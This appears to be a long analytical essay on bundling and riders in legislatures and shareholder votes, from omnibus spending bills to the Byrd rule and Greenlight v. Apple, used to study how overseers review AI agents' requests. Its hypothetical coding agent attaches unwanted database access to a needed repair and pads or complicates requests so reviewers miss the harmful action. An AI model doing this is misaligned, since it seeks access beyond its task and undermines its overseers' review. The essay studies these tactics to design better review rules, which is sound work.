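### Many small approvals

A single reviewer who judges a long series of small requests can avoid an overall loss by refusing every request worth less than 0. But a busy reviewer might ignore losses of less than a tenth of a point, and could then lose almost 10 points over a hundred requests.

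Small risks accumulate too. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) considers agents with many skills, each of which might cause a violation. If skill *i* causes one with probability *p*ᵢ, and the skills are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ). By the same formula, a hundred requests with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of 63%. The paper also gives an adjusted version that averages the risks, weighted by how often the agent uses each skill, so a hundred equal risks of 1% average to 1%. This average may help when comparing agents, but a reviewer who relied on it would not see the risk accumulating.

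Some harms appear only when actions are considered together. For example, Anthropic notes that a user's request for Claude to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers with fake clicks. Anthropic's monitoring method summarizes individual interactions and then combines the summaries so a reviewer can look for patterns. A list of actions may still not be enough. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that the same actions can have different consequences in a different order, and that the record of an interaction leaves out some of what matters.

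*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends measuring both single steps and whole episodes. Checks on each step suit rules an agent must never break, such as a ban on leaking secrets, while checks on the whole episode can catch harm that builds up over many steps.

A reviewer can check the combined effect of the requests by comparing the result of each new one with the situation when the job began, rather than after the last approval. In the example with four policies, a final vote between *w* and *z* would restore *z*, because every voter prefers it. In Câmara and Eguia's first example, every voter would reject the package of everything that had passed if it were put to a final vote.

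A proposer who expected a final vote would plan for it, as she would for a limit of one bill. She could still combine wanted and unwanted actions, as long as the total was acceptable. A final vote also comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as leaking customers' data, so the reviewer needs to see the running total before approving each step.

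## Omnibus bills and riders

A proposer can pass a rider that would fail alone by attaching it to a bill the vetoer needs. The vetoer will accept both as long as the rider does no more harm than losing the bill would. This works even when there aren't several voters to play off against each other.

That limit depends on what the vetoer expects to happen after a veto. Suppose a year's spending bill is worth 10 points to a president.

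| What follows a refusal | Value to the president | Most harm a rider can do |
|---|---|---|
| The government shuts down | −30 | 40 |
| A stopgap continues last year's spending | 8 | 2 |
| Congress sends the bill back without the rider | 10 | 0 |

The bill is equally good in all three rows, but it can carry a very harmful rider in the first and none in the last. President Ford's veto over the base closures belongs near the bottom of the table, because Congress soon sent him the same spending with a modified clause. A proposer who wants to pass a rider would prefer the situation in the top row, and one way to create it is to send the bill just before a deadline.

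### The federal budget as a vehicle

The US budget is the standard case because Congress has to fund the government every year, and much of the government closes if it doesn't. Congress traditionally provided this funding through 13 separate spending bills. When some of them are late, it passes a continuing resolution, a law that provides funding in the meantime. The first continuing resolution, in 1876, lasted ten days.

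Devins's 1988 article *Appropriations Redux* describes how these stopgaps changed. Until 1981 they were fairly simple and usually lasted less than three months. After that, they often funded many or all federal operations for a full year and carried unrelated legislation. The House added a 200-page crime law to one resolution in the mid-1980s, and the Senate added 125 amendments. A simple stopgap puts the president in the second row of the table, where refusing does little harm. Once Congress had turned the stopgap into the main funding bill, refusing it meant a shutdown.

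President Reagan complained about omnibus spending bills in his State of the Union address in January 1988. According to the Wilson Center's *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences*, he slammed down three stacks of budget bills weighing 42 pounds and said he would not sign another. For the second year in a row, Congress had rolled all 13 spending bills into one resolution. It provided $605 billion and, with its accompanying report, ran to 2,100 pages. Reagan mocked its funding for cranberry and crawfish research, and critics also objected to $25 million for an airport in the House Speaker's district.

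Reagan's budget office listed $970 million of waste in the resolution, less than 0.2% of the total. But a rider's cost may not reflect its importance. One provision in the same resolution forced the publisher Rupert Murdoch to sell his newspapers in places where he also owned television stations. The item veto Reagan wanted might not have helped him much, since Devins cites a paper by Fisher arguing that it could not have applied to the resolution's local projects.

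Reagan threatened to veto any such package, whatever it contained. Enough members of Congress promised to support him to sustain a veto, and the Wilson Center credits the speech with embarrassing Congress into better habits for at least six of the next seven years. We can't tell how much of the change came from the threat and how much from embarrassment, because both parties had stood to applaud him and may have wanted to stop passing these packages anyway. The change did not last. In 1998 the House minority leader, Richard Gephardt, dropped a 40-pound bill on a table and said Reagan had been right.

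### Beating a veto or saving time

Scholars had agreed that omnibus bills were increasingly important but had no technical definition of one. In *Hitching a Ride*, Krutz (2001) set out to provide a definition, assembled data on the bills of each Congress, and used the Policy Agendas Project, which sorts legislation by subject. By his count, omnibus bills peaked in the 1980s at about a fifth of all major legislation.

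In his account, an omnibus bill has a nucleus with wide support, and party leaders decide what to attach to it, often measures that have become too controversial to pass alone. Nearly all the omnibus bills he identified became law, although the great majority of ordinary bills fail. The important decision for a measure's supporters is therefore whether the leaders will attach it, which can depend heavily on who the leaders are. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Democrats used omnibus bills to pass environmental protections that Republicans opposed. From 1995, after winning control of Congress, Republicans used the same method to move environmental policy the other way.

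The success rate probably partly reflects selection, because leaders put together bills they expect to pass and presumably leave out measures that would cause the whole bill to fail. Some attachments might also have passed alone if Congress had found time for them.

The main argument for a more innocent reading of omnibus bills is also about time. The Wilson Center accepts that they let Congress finish its work by the end of the year and avoid long negotiations between the two chambers, though it dislikes the other provisions that get in. Devins points to a 1985 deficit law that gave committees a reason to be late. If a committee cut its own spending bill and passed it on time, the bill could be cut again automatically if other committees overspent. Late bills then ended up in one resolution without anyone needing to plot against the president. Krutz himself concludes that omnibus bills are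 good for legislatures and have value for democratic politics.

Hanson (2010), in *Taming the Senate*, finds both motives in the history of spending bills for fiscal years 1976 to 2009. Leaders whose party was divided tended to use omnibus bills to get the budget passed at all, while leaders of a unified party were more likely to use them to advance partisan policy. He argues that leaders turn to omnibus bills when the majority party's views are far from those of the members whose votes it needs, because separate bills would then face hostile amendments or filibusters (in which a minority of senators prevents a final vote).

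His main example of the partisan kind ended in January 2004. Senate Democrats, then in the minority, had won amendments on overtime pay and media ownership to a large spending bill. Republican negotiators removed them while reconciling the House and Senate versions, and the rules barred amendments to the result. The Democrats blocked a final vote at first, but on the second attempt, with a shutdown looming, eleven of them changed sides and the Senate voted 61 to 32 to end debate. Their leader, Tom Daschle, explained that nobody wanted "to be accused of shutting the government down". Senators who could block the bill gave in to the same pressure that a president faces when he can only veto a whole package.

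The two readings are compatible. A bundle that leaders assemble only to save time still prevents everyone else from refusing individual parts, and someone can add a rider to it just as easily. So even if an AI agent has a good reason for combining requests, its overseer has little evidence that each one belongs in the bundle.

### Threatening a veto over a single rider

A president who can't strike a rider can still threaten to veto the whole bill unless Congress removes the rider. Political scientists traditionally doubted that this would achieve much, because legislators would ignore a threat they didn't believe, and if they believed it completely, they would learn exactly what the president would accept and offer no more than that, like the proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

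Hassell and Kernell (2016), in *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills*, summarize their test of this view on 989 riders to annual spending bills from 1985 to 2008, some of which had drawn a formal veto threat. Their counts for each Congress add up to 261 threatened riders, more than four in five of which came from the House Appropriations Committee. President Clinton threatened no riders in 1993–94, when Democrats controlled both chambers, and 101 in the next six years, when he faced a Republican Congress. But President George W. Bush threatened 66 riders between 2003 and 2006, when his own party controlled both chambers.

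After allowing for other differences, Hassell and Kernell estimate that a veto threat raised the chance that Congress would remove a typical rider before final passage from 18% to 58%, although the president had no power to strike the rider himself.

These estimates come from a statistical model, and presidents did not choose which riders to threaten at random. They may have threatened riders that many senators also disliked and would have removed anyway, which would make threats look more effective than they were. They may also have saved threats for riders that were likely to survive, which would make threats look less effective than they were. The model's controls correct for this only to the extent that they capture what made a rider vulnerable.

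A veto threat can work against a single item, even though the veto covers the whole bill, partly because it arrives while the proposer can still take the item out. The proposer usually has much more to lose from a refusal than from dropping one item. In the coding example, an approved request for the repair, the rewrite and the database access gives the agent 14 points, and one without the access gives it 11. If the agent thinks the overseer will refuse the larger request with probability *p*, that request is worth 14(1 − *p*). A threat that raises *p* above 3/14, or about 21%, is therefore enough that the agent should drop the access.

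The overseer also loses nothing by carrying out the threat in this case, because the request is worth 0 to it, the same as a refusal. A proposer that takes everything it can leaves the vetoer with no reason to avoid a veto. If the repair were worth 7.5 to the overseer, it would lose 1.5 points by refusing, and the threat would be somewhat harder to believe. Similarly, the prospect of a very damaging shutdown weakens a president's veto threat only if the bill would leave the president much better off than the shutdown would.

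Hassell and Kernell stress a different reason. The president leads a party and, by making a public threat, tells its members in Congress which provisions to fight over. They found effects almost entirely in the Senate, where a minority can obstruct bills much more easily than in the House. Threats made the Senate 15% more likely to remove the rider and 14% more likely to face a filibuster. They also made it 19% more likely that the Senate would fail to pass the bill separately and send it to negotiations with the House as part of an omnibus, which is a larger bundle than the original bill.

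An overseer has no allies inside an AI agent to fight on its behalf, so only the first reason applies here. Whether it works depends on how well the agent predicts refusals, and Qwen3-Next-80B predicted them poorly in the bargaining games.

### Sweetening a reform

A proposer can also add something that opponents want to a bill, so that they resist it less. *Strategic compromise, policy bundling and interest group power* (Bellani, Fabella and Scervini, 2023) examines this with education bills. It distinguishes reforms that widen access to education, which teachers' unions tend to support, from reforms meant to raise its quality, which they tend to oppose.

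In their model, a government proposes some amount of each reform, and then it and the union both spend effort on winning votes in the legislature. The more the union dislikes the proposal, the harder it fights. To improve the bill's odds, the government therefore proposes less quality reform and more access reform than it would like. Even a government with no interest in access will include some, because this makes the union fight less hard. The union can only make the bill less likely to pass, whereas the overseer in the coding example can refuse things outright.

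To test this, Bellani and colleagues collected drafts of education bills from 2008 to 2013 in California, Illinois and Texas, which together passed 12% of the education legislation enacted in the country in that period. California and Illinois have some of the strongest teachers' unions, while Texas has one of the weakest. They used automated text analysis to classify each bill by the kind of reform and its direction, and matched it to its author and to the strength of teachers and their unions in the author's district.

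Stronger opposition went with less quality reform. When a bill combined quality with access reforms, this negative relationship was counteracted, as the model predicts.

The result is consistent with sweetening, but bundling was not randomly assigned. Bill authors who combine the two kinds of reform may also be better at passing bills, or may write milder quality reforms. The second possibility complicates the test because, in the model, a government facing a strong union both bundles the reforms and softens the quality reform. A bundled bill might therefore pass because its author left out stricter quality measures.

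If sweetening is the explanation, the bundle is closer to a logroll than to hostage-taking, because the unions get something they want that the government might not have offered otherwise. The coding agent makes the same kind of offer when it adds the tests to win approval for the rewrite. A rider on a must-pass bill, by contrast, gives the vetoer nothing extra, because the vetoer would have got the bill without it.

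### The moratorium on state AI laws

People rarely vote on the same provision both inside a bundle and by itself. Congress came close to doing so in 2025, with a ban on state regulation of AI that was included in President Trump's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the House had passed a stricter version of the ban, which outlawed any state regulation of AI. House members could not vote for the rest of the bill without also voting for the ban.

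Under the Senate's Byrd rule, the bill could pass with a simple majority only if its provisions affected the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funding. States could take the money only if they did not regulate AI, which put a second bundle inside the first. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of holding $42 billion in broadband funding "hostage".

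Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter and narrower ban with Cruz but withdrew her support a day later. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. StateScoop describes it as a ten-year ban, while Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) gives its length as five years and cites an estimate that it would have blocked at least 200 state laws.

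Neither chamber's vote measures how many members wanted the moratorium. A House member who voted for the bill may have cared only about taxes. In the Senate, Cruz and Blackburn had agreed on a version of the moratorium just before the vote, yet with 99 votes for removal, at least one of them must have voted to remove it. Once the deal had collapsed, its supporters had little to gain from voting to keep a provision that was going to be removed anyway. The two chambers also had different texts and different members. Still, the separate vote clearly mattered, since the Senate then passed the rest of the bill without the moratorium. Senators could remove one provision because they could amend the bill, which a president who receives a finished bill can't do.

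House leaders tried again that November to pass the moratorium, this time through the annual defence bill. The bill was an obvious choice because, as Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened in defence bills. This suggests that large bills are often just the quickest way to pass ordinary measures. The California Attorney General's Office asked Congress not to let this one become a "vehicle" for overriding state laws. The bill that passed in December ran to 1,259 pages and had a section on AI, but according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*, it did not include the moratorium.

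So the managers of a must-pass bill cannot attach just any rider to it. They also lose if the bill fails, and a rider that enough members would fight can do them more harm than good. The agent makes the same calculation when it drops the database access, although the reports do not establish that the House leaders reasoned this way.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the leftover broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States again had to choose between money and their own AI laws, but this time Congress had not voted on the choice.

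In 2026 the White House and its allies tried to pair preemption of state AI laws with more attractive legislation. In March, PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026) reported a plan to add it to a package of children's online safety bills. By June, Blackburn was negotiating a version that would block state regulation of AI for three years, according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, which she had long championed, along with protections against deepfakes and required age checks.

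This was a logroll for Blackburn, who had stopped the moratorium when it came with nothing she wanted and was now willing to write it into her own bill. But the children's bill, though popular, was not must-pass. The Senate had approved it 91 to 3 in 2024, and it then died in the House without shutting anything down. A bill that Congress can do without protects a rider much less than a budget does.

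The package stalled in July. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, reports that a White House meeting ended without Trump's endorsement. The House had meanwhile advanced its own children's safety package, which lacked the Senate's support. Lack of trust was probably a problem too, because a logroll needs each side to believe that the other will deliver. After Blackburn abandoned the 2025 deal, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) said she had damaged trust in both chambers.

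By mid-November 2026, the Senate's defence bill for 2027 had gained a different rider, an amendment that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026). At the end of the month, Broadband Breakfast reported that none of the previous year's main attempts to override state AI laws had been a statute. The leading House bill on the subject would limit new state rules for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, wants it to leave stricter state laws in place, and Democrats take control of the House in January.

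## Rules against joining unrelated matters

An item veto lets the vetoer reject part of a bundle after it is proposed. A rule could instead forbid the proposer from bundling. If the company in the coding example required a separate request for each action, the overseer would need only a package veto. The agent would request the repair alone, and each side would get 6 points, the same as under an item veto.

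Existing rules usually forbid only unrelated combinations, so a dam and its power line can still be proposed together. Someone has to decide what counts as related, and someone has to object when a proposer breaks the rule. These two jobs are handled very differently under state constitutions, US Senate rules and federal securities rules.

### One subject per bill

Forty-three of the 50 states limit each bill to a single subject, according to CSG Midwest's *In the Midwest, every state constitution has a 'single subject' rule* (2024). The law firm Duane Morris quotes Washington's version, under which no bill may "embrace more than one subject", and Arizona's, which also allows "matters properly connected therewith". It also quotes a statement that the rule is meant to stop legislatures from passing "unpopular measures on the backs of popular ones". Unlike most governors' item vetoes, the rule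 also covers laws that spend no money.

Courts enforce the rule when someone challenges a law that has already passed. Their main difficulty is that a subject can be defined as broadly as anyone likes. A repair and a rewrite are two subjects if we call them bug-fixing and code style, but one if we call them both software maintenance. If the agent adds database access, "running the service" covers all three. In 2024 the Nebraska Supreme Court upheld a law that restricted both abortion and gender-affirming care for minors, reasoning that both were medical care.

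Briffault's *The Single-Subject Rule* finds that neither courts nor commentators have defined "single subject" clearly and consistently. They also disagree about how far judges should defer to legislatures. Briffault writes that for a century and a half, state courts have generally interpreted "subject" broadly and rejected most challenges. They have found more violations in recent decades, but he describes the decisions as an unpredictable mix of "I know it when I see it" rulings. A legislature can therefore often defend a bundled bill by naming a broader subject.

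In *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, Gilbert (2006) argues that courts have traditionally aimed the single-subject rule at the wrong practice, logrolling. In 1984 the Ohio Supreme Court, quoted in the Dayton Daily News' *Changes needed with Ohio’s one-subject rule*, cited a definition of logrolling in which several minorities combine their proposals to win a majority that perhaps none could win alone. Gilbert says these trades are not necessarily harmful, and that the public can see a compromise more easily in one act than across several. He considers riders a separate and more threatening practice, and proposes replacing the legal definitions of "subject" with a political one.

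His distinction suggests testing a provision by asking what else the proposer would withdraw if it were removed. Suppose the coding agent asks for the repair, the rewrite and the tests. Without the rewrite, it would drop the tests too, so it is offering the tests in exchange for the rewrite, and the overseer gains 3 points from the exchange. If the agent asks for the repair and the database access, it would still want to do the repair without the access, so the access is a rider.

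A test based on topic could easily get both cases wrong, because the rewrite and the tests might concern different parts of the software, while the repair and the access both concern the database. But the test based on withdrawal needs information that only the proposer has, and an agent that wanted database access would have a reason to claim that it would not do the repair without that access. Logrolls can also do harm. In Câmara and Eguia's first example, each of the three bills is a trade that benefits two voters, yet every voter ends up worse off.

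### Items that do not belong in a budget bill

The Senate uses a narrower test. Most major bills need 60 votes to end debate. A reconciliation bill, which carries out Congress's budget plan, gets at most 20 hours of debate and can pass with a simple majority. In the early 1980s, committees began adding unrelated measures to these bills. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022), Senator Robert Byrd complained in October 1985 that one of them contained 122 extraneous items. The Senate adopted his rule against such items by 96 votes to 0, and Congress made it permanent in 1990.

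The rule treats a provision as extraneous if any of these is true:

- It changes neither spending nor revenue, nor the terms on which the government spends or collects money.
- It costs money, and the committee that wrote it has missed its budget target.
- It is outside that committee's area of responsibility.
- Its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its effect on policy.
- It adds to the deficit in years after those the bill covers, and nothing else offsets the cost.
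- It changes Social Security, the public pension and disability programme.

The Byrd rule takes effect only if a senator objects. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) explains, the presiding officer then rules on the objection with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's expert on procedure. If the objection succeeds, the bill loses only the offending text, and the Senate continues with the rest. The provision's supporters need 60 votes to waive the rule or overturn the ruling. That is about as many as the provision would have needed alone, so they gain little by attaching it to a reconciliation bill if even one opponent objects successfully.

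The Congressional Research Service counted 83 of these objections between 1985 and September 2022, of which 73 succeeded at least in part. It also counted 69 Senate votes on motions to waive the rule, of which 60 failed. The rule therefore usually holds once a senator invokes it, but these figures do not measure how many extraneous items it keeps out. Senators presumably prefer to raise objections they expect to win, which increases the success rate. However, the count leaves out anything that committees remove or rewrite before a bill reaches the floor, when the parliamentarian reviews drafts in a process known as a "Byrd bath".

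Rewriting a provision can get it past the rule. In 2015 the House passed a reconciliation bill that repealed the individual mandate, which required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a tax penalty. Repealing it together with a similar mandate for employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but the parliamentarian advised that the budget effect was merely incidental to a policy that covered 270 million people. The Senate then kept the mandate and reduced the penalty to zero. Some people argued that this was the same policy, but the parliamentarian allowed it because the penalties were "inherently budgetary".

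In 2021 the Senate used the same test to remove an increase in the federal minimum wage. Budget officials had estimated that a nearly identical bill would add $76.9 billion to deficits over ten years, but a provision with a large effect on the budget can still fail the test if its effect on policy is larger.

Sometimes the proposer has to give something up. In the 2017 tax law, Congress offset the cost of its corporate tax rate cut with other measures, so it could make that cut permanent. It did not fully offset its cuts to individual tax rates, so it made those temporary. Congress needed a tax bill in 2025 largely because the individual cuts were about to expire, and it was for this bill that Senator Cruz rewrote the moratorium on state AI laws as a funding condition.

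Social Security provisions carry a greater risk for the proposer. An opponent can use the Byrd rule to remove only the provision, or use another section of the budget law to take the whole bill off the floor. The choice of penalty affects whether bundling is worth the risk to a proposer. Suppose the coding agent asks for the repair, the rewrite and the access, and a reviewer notices the extra actions with probability *d*. If the reviewer removes only those actions, the agent expects 14(1 − *d*) + 6*d* points, which is never less than the 6 it would get by asking for the repair alone. If the reviewer refuses the whole request and does not let the agent try again, the agent expects 14(1 − *d*), so bundling is the better choice only if *d* is below 8/14, or about 57%.

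The harsher penalty also means the overseer loses the repair. If the agent can resubmit it immediately, the overseer loses only a little time, but the penalty deters the agent less.

### Separate votes for shareholders

Shareholders voting on a proposal from a company's management are probably the closest human equivalent to an overseer reviewing an agent's request. Management works on the shareholders' behalf and knows more about the company than they do. Only the board of directors can propose a change to the company's charter, and shareholders can approve or reject the change but not amend it.

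*Quieting the Shareholders' Voice* (Cox, Ferri and colleagues, 2016) describes how managers in the 1980s offered shareholders a small immediate dividend in the same proposal as a new share structure that gave the managers control of the votes. Shareholders generally approved these packages despite the long-term harm. Managers would not have needed to join the two parts if both had benefited shareholders.

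In 1992 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, required companies to give shareholders a separate vote on "each separate matter". The rule applies whether or not the matters are related, so it avoids the disputes about relatedness that trouble state courts. It is meant to spare shareholders from having to accept something they dislike to get something they want, and to let them tell the board what they think of each item.

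However, the rule has a large gap, because management can still make one proposal conditional on the approval of another, which works like a linking clause. Shareholders who want the dividend must then also vote for the new share structure, even though each proposal has its own box on the form. The board may not even be able to tell from their votes what they think of the structure. Cox and colleagues cite the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Ehud Kamar, who consider the rule too weak because it allows such conditions.

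#### Greenlight Capital v. Apple

In 2013 Apple asked its shareholders to approve four changes to its charter in a single vote. The changes would help introduce majority voting for directors, set a tiny face value for Apple's shares, remove obsolete wording, and end the board's power to issue preferred stock without shareholder approval. Preferred stock carries greater rights than ordinary shares. The hedge fund Greenlight Capital, which owned 1.3 million Apple shares, wanted the board to use this power to return money to investors. Greenlight supported at least two of the changes and asked Apple to split the proposal, then sued when Apple refused.

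In *Greenlight Capital, L.P. et al v. Apple, Inc.* (2013), Judge Richard Sullivan blocked the vote five days before the shareholders' meeting. Apple had argued that shareholders faced only one question, whether to amend the charter, which is like calling abortion and gender-affirming care a single subject. Sullivan replied that if he accepted this argument, the rule would forbid almost nothing.

Apple also claimed that the other changes were technical, so shareholders could in effect vote on the preferred stock alone. But it had told the court that delaying the change to the shares' face value would cost it fees. Sullivan thought that even technical items could influence the vote and make the result harder to interpret. He gave no weight to the fact that other companies bundled proposals or that the SEC had not objected to this one. Finally, Apple said that all the changes were good for shareholders.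 Sullivan answered that only shareholders had the right to decide that.

The ruling was preliminary, so Sullivan only had to find that Greenlight would probably win. He stopped the vote instead of waiting because the result would have been hard to undo. Apple counted unvoted shares as votes against a change, which made the board's power harder to remove but would also have made it harder to restore. Apple put the cost of a new vote at about $3 million, a small sum for a company then worth about $400 billion. iClarified's *Greenlight Drops Lawsuit Against Apple After Achieving Desired Result* (2013) reports that Greenlight dropped the case a week after the ruling.

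Greenlight could sue because a federal appeals court had decided in 1999 that shareholders could enforce the rule themselves. The SEC had told the court it needed their help because it had too few staff. Most shareholders have little reason to sue, since they would pay for the lawsuit and share the benefit with everyone else. But Greenlight had a large stake and a specific plan that Apple's proposal would have blocked.

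In 2014 the SEC weakened the rule in guidance written partly in response to the case. It said its staff would not ordinarily object if a company combined any number of minor changes with one important change, or combined matters that were "inextricably intertwined". It also let companies put several important changes to an executive share plan in one proposal. Cox and colleagues cite the online retailer Groupon, which gave its shareholders separate votes on changes like these. The shareholders agreed to let it issue more shares but refused to raise the limit on how many each person could receive.

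#### How often companies bundle proposals

To find out how common bundling was, Cox and colleagues started with a database of about 220,000 management proposals at large and medium-sized US companies from 2003 to 2012. They excluded routine votes, such as those to elect directors or approve auditors. They also excluded mergers, which Bebchuk and Kamar had already studied, and pay proposals, which the SEC had exempted. This left 5,326 proposals, of which 3,143 concerned how the company was run.

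Reading all of these would have cost too much, so Cox and colleagues chose two groups. One contained 1,000 changes to charters or bylaws that the database had placed in general categories rather than under a specific topic. The other contained 520 proposals to end staggered boards, in which only some directors face election each year. Investors usually want to end staggered boards because such boards make takeovers harder, so a less popular change could easily pass as part of one of these proposals. Cox and colleagues dropped 171 proposals for which they lacked documents, then read the remaining 1,349 and classified them under four definitions of bundling.

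| Definition | A proposal counts if it has more than one item and ... | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | no further condition | 388 | 28.8% |
| Material | at least one item is important to shareholders | 317 | 23.5% |
| Multiple material | at least two items are important | 252 | 18.7% |
| Negative | at least one important item reduces shareholders' rights | 84 | 6.2% |

To decide which items were important and which were harmful, they used corporate governance ratings, the voting policies of large investors, and the advice of firms that tell investors how to vote. They counted the parts of a single change as one item. They acknowledge that some of these judgments were subjective.

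The percentages are probably much higher than the rate for all management proposals, because the researchers deliberately looked where bundling was likely. If none of the other proposals about how companies were run were bundled, the generic rate among all 3,143 would be about 12%.

Many of the bundles also look harmless. The important items included 465 that increased shareholders' rights and 148 that reduced them. In 92 cases, a proposal to end a staggered board also let shareholders remove directors without giving a reason. In Delaware, where nearly half of public companies are incorporated, the law generally gives shareholders that right once the board is no longer staggered, so the second change may often have followed from the first. Of the 148 items that reduced shareholders' rights, 55 shared a proposal with one that increased them, which is a clearer cause for concern.

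#### When advisers judge the whole package

On average, only 4.2% of shareholder votes went against bundled proposals, and 13.6% went against those with a harmful item. Many investors rely on advice from the firm ISS, whose stated policy was to support a bundle if its combined effect was good for shareholders. ISS opposed 31 of the 84 bundles with a harmful item, and seven of the 31 failed. When ISS supported a bundle with a harmful item, only 6.1% of votes went against the bundle.

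ISS's policy uses the acceptance rule from the knapsack problem, supporting a package if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In 2011 the biotechnology company Life Technologies proposed ending its staggered board together with two changes that ISS disliked, one limiting where shareholders could sue and the other affecting preferred stock. ISS recommended the package because it valued the change to the board more than it disliked the others, and 0.7% of votes went against it.

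Adding up the effects is also difficult. ISS and its main competitor, Glass Lewis, both gave advice on 329 of the bundles. At least one of them opposed 46 of these, but both opposed only 17. ISS's reports mentioned that a proposal was bundled only 12.9% of the time, so investors could not rely on them to learn that it was.

This evidence does not show how many harmful items would have failed in a separate vote. Investors follow ISS's advice, but they may also dislike a proposal for the same reasons ISS does, so the voting figures do not measure ISS's influence exactly. Still, ISS would have opposed two of the three changes at Life Technologies if shareholders had voted on them separately, so bundling probably mattered there.

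Cox and colleagues want advisers to oppose every improperly bundled proposal, even if shareholders would gain from it overall. ISS had sometimes been almost as strict. In 2011 it told investors in Holly Corporation that it would oppose a bundle if any one part was bad for shareholders. If the agent in the coding example expected its overseer to apply that policy, it would ask only for the repair.

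### A test and someone to apply it

An overseer who follows such a policy will sometimes have to refuse a bundle that is better than nothing. Miller's doubt about commitments applies here, because the agent may not believe that the overseer will refuse. An adviser such as ISS has an advantage over a single shareholder, since it reviews thousands of proposals a year and can give up a small gain on one to discourage bundling in the rest. A company whose agents make thousands of requests is in a similar position, though this is an inference, because all the evidence on these rules comes from legislatures and shareholders.

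The company would also need a test that the agent could not pass by describing its request differently. "One task per request" has the same weakness as the single-subject rule, because the agent can describe everything it asks for as one task. Part of the Byrd rule works better. A provision that sets the terms of government spending can normally stay if removing it would change the estimated cost, and budget officials make that estimate, not the committee that wrote the provision. The Virginia court's removal test could serve the same purpose for a coding agent, provided that someone other than the agent ran it.

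Whoever applies the test also needs a reason to look for violations. Opposing senators have one and lose little by objecting. An engineer who needs the service working again tonight has a reason to ignore the database access, much as ISS accepted the changes it disliked at Life Technologies. A company could have the test applied by a reviewer who gets no credit for finishing the repair. But a reviewer rewarded for every item removed might also separate a data transfer from the backup that makes it safe.

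## Large proposals and limited attention

In the coding example, the overseer sees the database access in the request and approves it anyway to get the repair. Bundling can also work when the overseer doesn't notice the access. The earlier calculations cover only overseers who read and understand everything in a request.

An overseer who notices every action in a request will accept a harmful one only if the rest of the request makes up for the harm. If the overseer overlooks the harmful action, the request only needs enough other material to make that action hard to find. An item veto doesn't solve this, because overseers can't strike an item they haven't noticed. Some riders on omnibus bills presumably pass this way too, since few legislators can read 2,100 pages before a vote.

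### How size affects the chance of finding a bad change

Suppose an agent makes 60 changes in a day, one of them harmful, and a reviewer has an hour to check them. The harmful change could be anywhere, and the reviewer always recognizes it on reading it. The reviewer needs two minutes to open a request and work out its purpose, then one minute to read each change in it. After reading ten changes in the same request, the reviewer loses concentration and approves the rest of that request unread. When the hour ends, the reviewer approves any remaining changes. These figures are invented.

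| Changes in each request | Requests | Changes read | Chance of finding the harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 3 | 30 | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 83% |
| 5 | 12 | 42 | 70% |
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 33% |

With a single large request, the reviewer stops after 12 minutes and leaves the rest of the hour unused. With 60 small ones, the reviewer spends 40 minutes opening requests. If each request contains *n* changes, the reviewer reads about *n*/(*n* + 2) of all the changes when *n* is ten or less, and about 10/*n* when *n* is twelve or more. The best size here is ten to twelve changes, but it would be different for a reviewer with more time or patience.

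Approving a request without reading it can also be a reasonable decision. If one request in a hundred contains a fault that would take an hour to fix, reading a request saves 36 seconds on average. A reviewer who takes longer than that to read each one would save time by approving everything. This stops being true if some faults do much more harm than an hour's lost time, and the reviewer may not know whether any do.

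The agent's choice depends on the same odds. Suppose the repair is still worth 6 to the agent but only 1 to the overseer, who would therefore refuse the whole request after noticing the database access. If the overseer notices the access with probability *d*, the agent expects 9(1 − *d*) from requesting both and 6 from requesting the repair alone. The agent gains by adding the access if *d* is below one third. In the table, *d* is below one third for the request with 60 changes but not for requests with ten.

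### Making a proposal hard to judge

A proposer can make a request harder to check without making it longer. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) models a designer, such as a bank selling savings products or a politician proposing reforms, who chooses whether a product is good or bad and whether to simplify or complicate it. The designer wants the reviewer to accept the product and gains more from acceptance if it is bad. The reviewer can see how complex the product is, but not whether the designer made it that way. She then checks its quality, but the check is more likely to mislead her if the product is complex, and at the highest level of complexity it is no better than tossing a coin.

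Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good proposal is worth 10 to the reviewer, a bad one 0, and refusal 4. She should accept if she is at least 40% sure that the proposal is good. If she starts out 70% sure and can't infer quality from complexity alone, a bad result from the check will make her refuse only if the check is wrong less than about 22% of the time. A designer with a bad proposal therefore wants to make it complex enough that she ignores the result.

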